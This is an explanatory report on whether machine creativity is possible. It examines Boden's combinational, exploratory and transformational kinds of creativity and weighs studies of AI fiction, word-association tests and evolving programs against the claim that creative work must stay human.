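# Whether creative work is permanently beyond AI

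## What the claim says and how Boden defines creativity

Whether machines can be creative is one of the founding questions of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalled in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that creativity, invention and discovery were among the aims named in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of the field. Many people have held that no machine will ever be able to do original creative work. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), an article in the journal *Work and Occupations*, links this belief to the idea that creative work depends on human judgment, interpretation and expression.

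Since 2022 the belief has persisted despite generators, models that learn from large collections of text, images or music and produce new examples on request. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". Hidde de Vries quoted the remark in a 2026 talk to web developers, *Creativity cannot be computed*, whose title expresses the opposite opinion.

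### Three claims in one

People who say that creativity is beyond machines may mean any of three things.

The claim about output is that machines cannot produce work that people would judge new, surprising and valuable. The software developer Steve Francia makes this claim in *Creativity in Negative Space* (2026). He argues that AI will not write a great novel or make a film that moves anyone, because training data contain only what already exists, and creative work starts with noticing what is missing.

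The claim about rules is narrower. On this view, a machine can work well within a field but cannot change the field's basic rules, the way a composer does by giving up tonality.

The claim about authorship is that nothing a machine produces is really creative, because the machine has no experience or intention to express.

Some of these claims could be refuted without refuting the others. A program that wrote superb waltzes in a familiar style would refute the claim about output but not the claim about rules. A program that founded a new school of painting would refute both, though someone could still say that no one was behind the paintings. That may be right, but it is a different claim from saying that a program could never produce such paintings.

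### What "permanently" demands

"Cannot" is also ambiguous. It may mean "not yet", in which case today's systems fall short but later ones may succeed. It may mean "not with this method", in which case the present approach is limited and going further would take a different kind of machine. Or it may mean "not by any machine", however it is built. Only the last reading makes creativity a permanent human domain. Someone who holds either of the weaker readings can still expect a creative machine within the decade.

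The three readings also need different support, though one good machine-written poem counts against all of them. A bad poem is evidence for "not yet". A long run of bad poems from ever larger models might be evidence for "not with this method". No number of bad poems establishes "not by any machine", which needs an argument about what machines are.

Writers tend to state the strongest reading and argue for a weaker one. Francia says "It won't", but his reason, that more data and more computing power do not supply the noticing, is an objection to a method. The philosopher Davide Andrea Zappulli, in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, comes closer to arguing "not by any machine". Drawing on the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, he argues that creativity means seeing reality in new ways, that this requires a living body that interacts with the world, and that genuine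 creativity is therefore beyond AI. But a robot has a body and interacts with the world, so requiring only a body would exclude only programs that lack one. To exclude every machine, he must also show that the body has to be alive and that no machine could be.

### The claim in forecasts about jobs

The belief has influenced forecasts of which jobs computers will take. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) scored 702 American occupations on how likely computers were to take them over. Carl Benedikt Frey studies work and technology at Oxford, and Michael Osborne is a professor of machine learning there. They argued that computers could already take over almost any task, given enough data, unless an "engineering bottleneck" prevented it. The three bottlenecks they named were perception and manipulation, social intelligence, and creative intelligence.

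Their account of creative intelligence draws heavily on Boden. They wrote that producing novelty is easy, but that it is hard to state human creative values clearly enough to put them into a program, and that those values vary between cultures and change over time. They accepted that machine creativity is possible in principle, but thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative jobs "in the next decades".

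Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on nine survey measures of what each job requires. Two of these, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, represented creative intelligence. The classifier put 47% of jobs at risk, and rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as fairly safe. It reproduced the hand labels well, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the labels were the researchers' own opinions, so the low risk for creative jobs mostly reflects those opinions and does not test them independently.

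A decade later, after ChatGPT and image generators had arrived, Frey and Osborne returned to the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. In 2013 they had written that a computer could make a subtle joke only if it had a rich enough database and some way of benchmarking its efforts. "We now have both," they reported. They conceded that machines could now automate creative tasks that centre on recombining existing ideas, but thought conceptual leaps were still beyond them. For example, a generator might write another Batman plot, but not Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

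Their argument is that AI does best where people know what to optimise, such as the score in a game, and that nobody can say what to optimise when the aim is something entirely new. They ask what prompt Marcel Duchamp would have typed to get *Fountain*, the porcelain urinal he presented as art. It's a good question, but Duchamp had no specification either, so the lack of one can't be what makes such a leap impossible. Their other point, that Duchamp had seen urinals in the real world while a generator has only its training data, is harder to dismiss.

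In 2013, Frey and Osborne's barrier covered creative work in general, which is roughly the claim about output. After the generators appeared, it covered only the leap, which is close to the claim about rules. Their "cannot" also became "not with this method". They now expected the bottlenecks to hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs", because they thought that simply enlarging existing models would bring diminishing returns. They even suggested, when GPT-4 was the leading model, that language models might be near their upper limit. They were wrong about that, as later models have gone far beyond GPT-4.

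Frey still thinks the method is reaching its limits. In the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), he says that the era of scaling is gradually ending and that AI needs new ideas. His example is Go, where human amateurs with computer help beat the best programs by steering them into positions they had not met in training. This is decent evidence that the programs were brittle, but little evidence about whether they were creative. Frey's official biography, INET Oxford's *Carl Benedikt Frey*, sums up his revised view as "genuinely original creativity" remaining a distinctly human advantage. It leaves out the condition about breakthroughs, which makes a claim about one method read like a claim about machines in general.

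### Boden's definition

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as the capacity to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. Ideas include poems, scientific theories, recipes and jokes. "Valuable" can mean useful, beautiful, simple, richly complex or just interesting. She thinks we should ask how creative an idea is and in what way, rather than whether it is creative. In her view, creativity draws on ordinary abilities such as memory, perception and self-criticism, and everyone has some degree of it.

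Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that produced it. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody in history has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. Her idea isn't H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first, but she was still imaginative. Boden concentrates on P-creativity because she wants to explain how any mind reaches an idea it did not have before, and the explanation is the same whether or not someone else had the idea earlier. The girl's credit depends on her not having read the play, so a generator that had learned from the text of *Macbeth* and reproduced the image would not earn it.

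"Surprising" has three meanings, each corresponding to a kind of creativity. An idea can surprise because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. It can surprise because nobody had noticed that a familiar style allowed it. Or it can surprise because it had seemed impossible.

### Three kinds of creativity

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, and it surprises us because the combination is improbable. Boden's main example is Macbeth, sleepless with guilt, longing for "Sleep that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". Sleep and knitting are both ordinary ideas, and putting them side by side takes no talent. The line works because the knitter is mending a torn sleeve rather than making a new garment, and sleep mends a worried mind. The lines that follow call sleep a bath after labour, a balm, and the second course of a feast, which in Shakespeare's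 time was the most nourishing one. A reader has to know all this, at least vaguely, to feel that the images are apt. Boden contrasts such links with shaking marbles in a bag, which also produces new combinations, but nearly all of them are worthless. Because combinational creativity draws on so much background knowledge, Boden thought it was the hardest kind for computers, although it is the easiest for people.

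The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, most of them unstated. Examples include tonal music, a school of painting and a theory of molecules. Anything that follows the rules belongs to the style, much as any string of words that follows English grammar is an English sentence. Some spaces are so small that people have exhausted them, as players have with the moves in noughts and crosses, but there are too many possible sonnets for people ever to write them all.

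Exploratory creativity finds new things inside a conceptual space without changing its rules. Boden's most modest example is the street artist who draws tourists in London's Leicester Square. Every portrait is new, though most are routine. One day the artist notices that the same way of sketching can capture the set of a head or the hint of a smile better than before. The artist has learned a new trick, but the style always allowed it. Boden compares this to turning off the motorway into a lane that was already on the map. She says that nearly everything professional artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring.

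Transformational creativity changes or drops a rule of the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. On the road map, this is re-routing the motorway. Boden's example comes from chemistry. If organic molecules must be strings of carbon atoms, a ring is ruled out as a structure for benzene, however long a chemist searches. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, which meant changing the constraint from an open curve to a closed one. This change opened up aromatic chemistry, which other chemists spent many years exploring.

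### Her verdict

In 2009, Boden used these distinctions to divide the popular objection into two claims. The first is that a computer could not generate performances that look creative. She considered this a factual claim, and a mistaken one, because there were already many lesser examples of AI creativity. She thought computers could model all three kinds of creativity, including transformation, and her best evidence was programs that evolve by altering their own rules. The second claim is that a computer would not "really" be creative however well it performed. Boden considered this a philosophical question with no settled answer, because it depends on disputed concepts such as meaning and consciousness. In this report's terms, the claims about output and rules are factual and the claim about authorship is philosophical.

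Boden cautioned that people might never engineer a new Shakespeare in practice. In the University of Sussex interview *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, she was blunter in doubting that machines would match human intelligence in general. Opponents of machine creativity can quote these remarks, but Boden did not hold that creativity must stay human. Her doubts were about the difficulty, and she repeatedly pointed out that human creativity doesn't work by magic either.

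She also passes on a warning from Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, against the "superhuman human fallacy", which is declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest human achievements, when most humans can't either. If everyone who makes a witty remark is creative, a machine need not equal Shakespeare to refute the claim about output. A sceptic could still say that only the greatest work is beyond AI, but that is a much narrower claim than the original.

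### Where the scheme is loose

Boden acknowledges that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred. Even a trivial change of rule permits something that was not possible before, so on a strict reading, an amateur painter who departs slightly from a teacher's style has transformed it. She prefers to count such tweaks as exploration, which means someone must judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. This makes the claim about rules hard to test, because a sceptic can dismiss anything a machine does as a tweak while an enthusiast calls the same change a transformation. A fair test has to specify in advance which rules of the field count as basic.

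Value is also a matter of judgment. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. If a machine produced a new style and the public hated it, their reaction would be weak evidence that the style had no value.

Boden died on 18 July 2025, aged 88. Neither the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) nor the colleagues' tributes in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* quote any view of hers on generators, so others have had to apply her scheme to them, and some think it is outdated. Dee Matthews, an artist and doctoral researcher, argues in a short workshop paper, *Disclosure and Dissolution* (2026), that Boden's vocabulary now "keeps AI legible as a tool". According to Matthews, universities hear "combinational, exploratory, transformational" and think "sophisticated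 search", then "not really creative", and finally "safe to use", which spares them from rethinking how they teach and assess. An earlier conference paper, *Creativity and AI*, locates the human bias in Boden's separation of creative products from "real" creativity.

Matthews offers no evidence of how universities use the terms, though the habit described is plausible. The criticism doesn't apply to Boden, who refused to conclude that "sophisticated search" is "not really creative". She counted searching a space well as exploratory creativity, and thought human artists and scientists do this nearly all the time.

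## Whether machines can do original work in existing styles

The claim about output is easiest to test on work that follows a field's existing rules, which in Boden's terms means combination and exploration. Boden considered combination the harder of the two for computers because of the background knowledge it needs. She wrote in 2009 that a program can combine stored concepts endlessly, but it also has to select the interesting combinations. No program then had an adult's lifetime stock of concepts, and Boden thought that using such a stock aptly would be extremely difficult for a program, though possible in principle.

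Boden considered JAPE, a program that makes up punning riddles, one of the best models of combining ideas she could find. One of its riddles is "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." Its programmers gave it rules for nine types of joke and a network of more than 30,000 entries, linked by meaning. They also had to add information about spelling, sound, grammar and syllables, because a pun on "locomotive" depends on sound as well as meaning. Boden judged the results good enough for a Christmas cracker. She thought they weren't funnier mainly because JAPE's associations are few and boring compared with ours. It couldn't make a joke about what the prime minister said yesterday.

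Exploration had gone much better, because someone who knows a style very well can sometimes write down its rules. The artist Harold Cohen worked on AARON, a drawing program, from the late 1960s. It progressed from line drawings to colour, and at one stage applied the paint itself. Major galleries showed its work. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that it used colour schemes he wouldn't have dared to try. So the claim about output was already doubtful by 2009, at least for styles that someone had turned into a program.

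A generator learns its rules from data rather than having them written by a person. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains, learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token from the text before it. To write, it repeatedly draws a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. UBC's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* compares this to drawing words from a hat that holds more copies of the likelier ones. Predicting text well requires learning which ideas go together, such as that sleep restores people or that knitting can mend as well as make. Boden said a program would need these associations to appreciate Macbeth's line about sleep, and generators acquired them as a by-product of learning to predict text.

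That removed her reason for ranking combination as the hardest kind. If anything, it reversed the ranking, since mixing familiar ideas is what generators do most readily, while AARON's kind of consistency became harder to achieve. AARON couldn't depart from its style because Cohen had built the style into the program, whereas a generator has only its probabilities to keep its work within a style.

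### Du Sautoy's list of limits

Early generators struggled to keep longer works coherent. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, author of *The Creativity Code* (2019), described the problem in an interview with the Goethe-Institut, *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*. The interview is undated but probably from about 2020, a couple of years before ChatGPT, because he answered a question about ten years ahead by referring to 2030. Du Sautoy did not think creativity had to remain human, and he thought machines might one day become conscious. But he said AI had trouble with anything that unfolds over time. Its prose lost direction after about 350 words, and an AI jazz improviser was listenable for 30 to 60 seconds, then boring because the music wasn't heading anywhere. He said programs also had trouble with ambiguous pronouns. If a government bans protesters from marching because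 "they feared violence", people know that "they" means the government, but du Sautoy said AI could not work that out.

The 350-word limit no longer holds. *StoryScope* (2026) compared AI stories with human ones and found nearly the opposite fault, as the AI plots had tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer loose ends. A human mystery might open at the funeral and go back through decades, whereas the AI version runs from the first clue to the reveal. Length still matters, but at a higher threshold. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) wrote that models could not yet balance coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words unaided, but expected that they eventually would. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling assistant developed with writers, calls current models "uncannily capable" of producing long texts,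 but adds that people have judged their unaided work inferior to human writing.

The pronoun problem also looks out of date, though the evidence is indirect. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge separately who had the ideas in a document and who wrote the prose, using documents averaging about 750 words. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026, was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97%. It's hard to see how it could do that without working out who "they" referred to. None of this settles the complaint about jazz, since a system that can keep a plot coherent may still ramble in a solo.

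Du Sautoy blamed narrow training data, citing a performance at the Barbican in London. An AI system learned from all of Bach's keyboard works except the English Suites, then filled in gaps in the suites. The audience found it quite hard to hear where Bach stopped and the AI began. The harpsichordist said he could tell exactly, partly because the AI's passages were too hard to play. Bach wrote music that he could play himself, while the program learned only from the notes. Today's generators learn from far more than notes, but they still have no physical experience of playing an instrument. Later experiments with fiction also found a split between general audiences and experts.

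### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, thinks language models' creativity has a limit that more data won't remove. In *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Dolan (2025) describes his argument, which Cropley published in the *Journal of Creative Behavior* that November. A creative product must be both effective and original, so Cropley multiplies a score for effectiveness by a score for novelty, each between 0 and 1. He bases both scores on the probability a model assigns to a word. After "The cat sat on the…", the word "mat" is very probable, so it fits but surprises nobody, while "red wrench" would surprise everybody but make no sense. Cropley therefore assumes that as a word's probability rises, its effectiveness rises and its novelty falls by the same amount.

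If a word's probability is p, its effectiveness is p, its novelty is 1 − p, and its creativity is p(1 − p). Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09. The highest possible score is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Cropley compares this maximum with a scale of human creativity that runs from private insights to legendary achievements. According to the abstract of his preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, the maximum falls on the boundary between amateur and professional.

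The algebra is right, and multiplying the two scores is reasonable because a product is zero if either part is missing. The problem is using probability to measure effectiveness. Hardly anyone would have predicted "knits" after "Sleep that" in Macbeth's line, so its p is close to zero, and the formula rates it as ineffective and therefore uncreative. Since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25 for any word, the same limit applies to Shakespeare and ChatGPT. Cropley avoids this by allowing that humans can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. But the argument as it stands seems to fail, because a word in a given place is just as effective whoever chose it. If "knits" works when Shakespeare picks it, it also works when a model does, however low its probability was.

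Some evidence suggests that models don't equate predictable writing with good writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) had models write very short stories and compare stories by other models. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made a model's own stories more predictable but barely shifted its preferences toward predictable stories when judging.

Measuring novelty one word at a time is also a mistake, because a text made of likely words can itself be unlikely. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a text has 200 words and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about 7 in 10 billion. But an unlikely text isn't necessarily surprising or valuable, since most dull 200-word emails are just as unlikely.

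Cropley's model also assumes that the program always takes the likeliest word or samples in a simple way. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) had GPT-4 always take the likeliest word while listing words as unrelated as possible, and it beat 96% of people. If taking the likeliest word removed novelty, GPT-4 should have done badly and adding randomness should help a lot, but Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found only a weak link between randomness and novelty in stories. A system can also write many drafts and keep the best one, as James Lei, who runs a legal-claims platform, points out in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*. He defines creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose", and Cropley's formula covers only the generation.

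Neuroscience News reports that turning up the randomness soon produces gibberish, so there is a real trade-off between randomness and coherence. But a trade-off at one setting of one procedure doesn't set a maximum for everything the procedure can write. Cropley also doesn't claim to have shown that no machine could do better. In the University of South Australia (2025) announcement of his paper, he says that expert-level creativity would require a "new architecture" that could generate ideas not tied to past statistical patterns. His argument, if it worked, would therefore support only the conclusion that this method can't reach expert-level creativity.

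### Blind comparisons of fiction

Cropley's conclusion implies that a language model can't match professional writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had tested almost exactly that a month earlier. They asked 28 writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American qualification in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own passages.

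In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won. For the prompted models, these percentages are converted from the published odds ratios.

| AI passages and readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, MFA-trained readers | 29% | 27% |
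| Prompted, general readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, MFA-trained readers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 80% | 70% |

With prompting alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's. The experts' preference on quality was modest (about 52% to 63%, allowing for the margin of error), but if AI could not reach a professional level, they should have preferred the human passages. The fine-tuned model was still a language model choosing one token at a time, so it falls under the "current design principles" that Cropley says can never reach professional standards.

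Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits of AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

The experiment has limits. The human writers were imitating other people, which may not be what they do best, the 450-word passages were far shorter than a novel, and general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. But this kind of imitation is exploration of an existing style, and the passages were new text rather than copies. The results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't do good original work in an existing style, and they come from models that were already old by late 2026.

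Other comparisons, with less demanding readers, had similar results. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which people couldn't distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Deena Weisberg of Villanova University co-wrote a 2026 study of short stories in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT stories often got higher ratings. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) adds that the readers were poor at telling the human stories from the ChatGPT ones. With only three stories of each kind, the results depend heavily on which human stories the researchers picked.

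### Tests of word association

Psychologists have also given models the tests they use on people. In the Divergent Association Task, a person lists ten words as different from one another as possible, and a program calculates the average distance in meaning between them. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, using 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the more creative half of people, and the top tenth scored higher still. The researchers also had GPT-4 and two weaker models write haikus and film synopses, and found that human writers covered a wider range of ideas. They suspect that these writers were skilled, unlike the members of the public who took the word test.

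*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews studies up to June 2026 and describes a similar pattern, in which models do better than the average person in most comparisons but worse than the best people. Even the advantage over the average person is uncertain. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a pooled analysis that cast doubt on the advantage some individual studies had found for AI.

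High scores on this test don't show that a model is creative, and the top humans' lead over the models doesn't show much about poetry. The test measures how far apart words are but not whether they are useful, and usefulness is what made combination hard for Boden's programs. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and the random lists outscored every model they tried. When the researchers required every word to relate to a given cue, the smaller models generally did best. The more advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue well but were less varied.

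Results for newer models suggest that size alone won't close the gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the word test to 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, and the same happened when the models wrote film plots. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates, but the pattern held when those models were excluded. Changes other than size could also improve scores, as fine-tuning did for the fiction.

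### The sameness of ideas

The most persistent weakness appears only across many outputs. A single word list containing "microscope" may look inventive, but the word stops being surprising when it keeps recurring. In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists.

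Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human ideas a model covers. They collected human answers to a task, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and counted how many had a close match among the model's answers. If people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, make a swing or hold up trousers, and the model suggests only the first two, it has covered two of the three ideas. A second group of people, equal in number to the model's answers, matched about 89% of the first group's ideas. The models averaged 35% on unusual uses, 39% on word association and 47% on Harry Potter fan fiction. In the fan fiction, they tended to miss fragmentary prose and passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter world.

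These were five small open models, several generations behind the best of 2026, and more randomness raised their coverage to 50–55%. The comparison is also a little unfair because it sets many people against one model answering many times. One novelist who wrote thousands of fan-fiction passages would probably cover a narrow range too. But each model added to the pool helped less than the last, and Neuroscience News describes a study in which different models kept arriving at the same ideas. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but resembled one another more. In Axios' *Study* (2025), the business professor Christian Terwiesch recommends that users counter this by asking a chatbot for several ideas at once and telling it to make them different.

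The newest models still have recognisable habits. *StoryScope* found that AI stories were about 20% more explicit and moralising than human ones on a five-point scale, and that 82% of the AI stories mentioned smells. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their ideas are recognisable too. When people wrote up a model's story ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a machine's 98% of the time.

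Work in a recognisable style can still be original. Fable 5.2 also named the author of all 15 new stories it saw by very popular writers, and nobody would call those writers unoriginal for being recognisable. Unlike a novelist's habits, which affect only that novelist's books, a model's habits can appear in the work of everyone who asks it for ideas.

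## Whether machines can change the rules of a field

A model that writes well in Han Kang's style is still working in a style that Han Kang created. Many people who accept that machines can do this think that they could never change a field's basic rules. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine follows its program or its training data.
2. Changing the basic rules of a field means going beyond both.
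3. So no machine can change the basic rules of a field.

One argument holds that machines can't change the rules of a field because a machine only follows instructions. If this works, it rules out every possible machine. But "follows" could mean that a machine obeys its instructions or that it is limited to what someone already had in mind. The argument depends on the second meaning, and a program can easily do something its author never thought of without disobeying its instructions.

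### Lovelace and Turing

The first premise goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was cautioning readers against exaggerated ideas about that machine, but later writers treated her remark as a general law about machines.

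Alan Turing answered two objections to machine creativity in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first was that a machine could never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work isn't just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine could never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out beforehand what they would do, and knowing a set of rules doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them.

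A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the surprises come from fixed rules. Turing considered that problem later in the paper, when he asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe its behaviour. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed. He suggested a parallel with the US Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while ordinary laws change.

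### Programs that change their own rules

Boden gave much the same reply, with working examples. She agreed that a program's rules determine what it can do, but pointed out that they may include rules for changing the program. A genetic algorithm, for instance, makes random changes to a program's other rules, keeps the versions that do best, and repeats this over many generations.

Her main example was a graphics program that Karl Sims described in 1991. It shows twelve images at a time, each drawn by its own small program. A person picks one or two, and Sims's program breeds the next generation from them. Some mutations only alter a colour or a shape. Others join two whole drawing programs together or nest one inside the other, so an image may look nothing like its parents.

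Boden thought Sims's program clearly transformed images, but doubted that it transformed styles. A style is a pattern that artists sustain and explore over time, and the program can't sustain one because a drastic mutation can occur at any time. People who try to steer it towards particular colours or shapes soon get features they didn't want. The sculptor William Latham avoided this by allowing only small mutations, such as a change to one number. His program made images he said he could never have imagined, but they still looked like his work, and the changes to his style were fairly superficial. Boden suggested a compromise in which drastic mutations are possible but very rare, leaving time to explore each new style.

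A machine can easily break a field's rules through random mutation. Choosing a change worth keeping and then working out what it allows is harder, and in Sims's case a person did the choosing.

Boden used an accident at the University of Sussex to answer critics who thought that even evolving programs could never gain a fundamentally new ability. The critics' favourite example was the first light sensor in biology. They said a simulated creature can evolve better eyes, but not the first eye if its programmer left light out of the simulation. The Sussex team, whose work Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, was using a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in real hardware. The algorithm instead produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. The result depended on the order in which the switches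 had been set and on a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench.

Nobody had planned for the circuit to detect radio waves, so it could do more than its designers had foreseen. But radio receivers were a century old, and the circuit changed nothing in electronics. Boden also conceded that researchers might not be able to get such results on purpose.

### Searching through sets of rules

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins questioned whether transformation is a separate kind of process at all. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, set out Boden's ideas in mathematical form. He started with a universe U of all possible ideas, and then defined three sets of rules:

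- R determines which ideas belong to the field. The ideas that R allows make up Boden's conceptual space.
- T is a creator's technique, or way of getting from one idea to the next.
- E determines which ideas are valuable.

Exploration means using T to find ideas that R allows and E rates highly. For example, an expert organist and a beginner may both harmonise a tune under the rules of Bach's style. They share R, but the expert has a much better T.

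Wiggins then observed that R and T can themselves be written down. All the rule sets that can be written in some language form a space, and a creator can search that space too. In the simplest case, a new rule set is worth having if it allows at least one idea that is valuable under E and that the old rules excluded. Transformation is then exploration in a space whose points are rule sets.

Boden replied that there is still a real difference, because only transformation alters the field's own rules. The rules that do the altering may stay fixed, as in a genetic algorithm. Both seem to be right, since Wiggins describes how the search works and Boden describes what it does to the field. Neither description gives a reason why a machine couldn't change a field's rules. A fixed top-level rule can't disqualify machines unless it also disqualifies people, since nobody chooses the rules by which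 their neurons learn.

Wiggins did add a condition that would exclude some machines, including the Sussex radio. He thought true transformation requires a creator to be "in some sense aware" of the rules it applies, and he classed happy accidents as a separate, "serendipitous" kind of creativity. A program can meet this condition if awareness only means having the rules in a form it can inspect and edit. But if awareness means conscious experience, the claim that machines can't change a field's rules becomes the claim about authorship.

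People have since built the search that Wiggins described. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) had GPT-4o separate a problem's fixed requirements from the assumptions it could drop, propose new assumptions, and solve the problem under those. This did better than their other methods on two open-ended design tasks, managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and cutting peak demand for electricity. On a set of 100 scientific problems, where they used a smaller model, searching without changing the rules did best overall. In some failures, the model proposed a meaningful rule change but didn't carry its consequences into the final answer. The rules of a traffic puzzle are not the rules of a field, but this is the procedure that, according to the argument, no machine can follow.

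### *The Creativity Code* and move 37

Du Sautoy wrote *The Creativity Code* (2019) partly out of worry about his own profession. He told the Goethe-Institut that mathematicians had seen Go as closer to their work than chess, because it depends more on intuition and patterns. When a program mastered Go, he wanted to know what else machines could create. In the book, an algorithm passes what he calls the Lovelace Test if it can repeatedly produce something truly creative and its programmer cannot explain how it did so. The second condition is odd, because a program could fail simply because its programmer had studied it more closely.

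Du Sautoy thought computers were well suited to exploration, which he said Boden put at 97% of human creativity. He also saw hints that they would be good at combination. For example, an algorithm that plays the blues could be crossed with the music of Pierre Boulez, though the result might be a cacophony. Transformation seemed harder to program, but he noticed that it often comes from dropping an assumption, and that a programmer can write a "meta rule" telling a machine to do that, although the creative part is choosing which assumption to drop.

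Du Sautoy's best-known example comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake. Du Sautoy says the move passed all three of Boden's tests because it was new, astonished the commentators, and helped win the game. He adds that a human player who had seen that strategy in the code would have deleted it.

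The move is strong evidence against the premise about training data. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's researchers said AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person making the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because it was choosing moves likely to win rather than moves a person would make.

But move 37 was always legal under the rules of Go, so du Sautoy counts it as exploration. One could object that the real conceptual space of Go is the unwritten lore of good play, and that AlphaGo broke with that. In Wiggins's terms, the rules (R) allowed the move, but human players' technique (T) would hardly ever have led them to it. AlphaGo had a different technique, which human players then learned from, and that is a bigger change than one good move but a smaller one than a new game.

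### The square root of minus one

In *The Creativity Code*, du Sautoy uses the square root of minus one as his example of a real transformation in mathematics. Multiplying an ordinary number by itself never gives a negative result, so many sixteenth-century mathematicians believed that no such root existed. Du Sautoy asks whether a computer would come up with it if all its data showed that no number has a negative square, but he leaves the question open.

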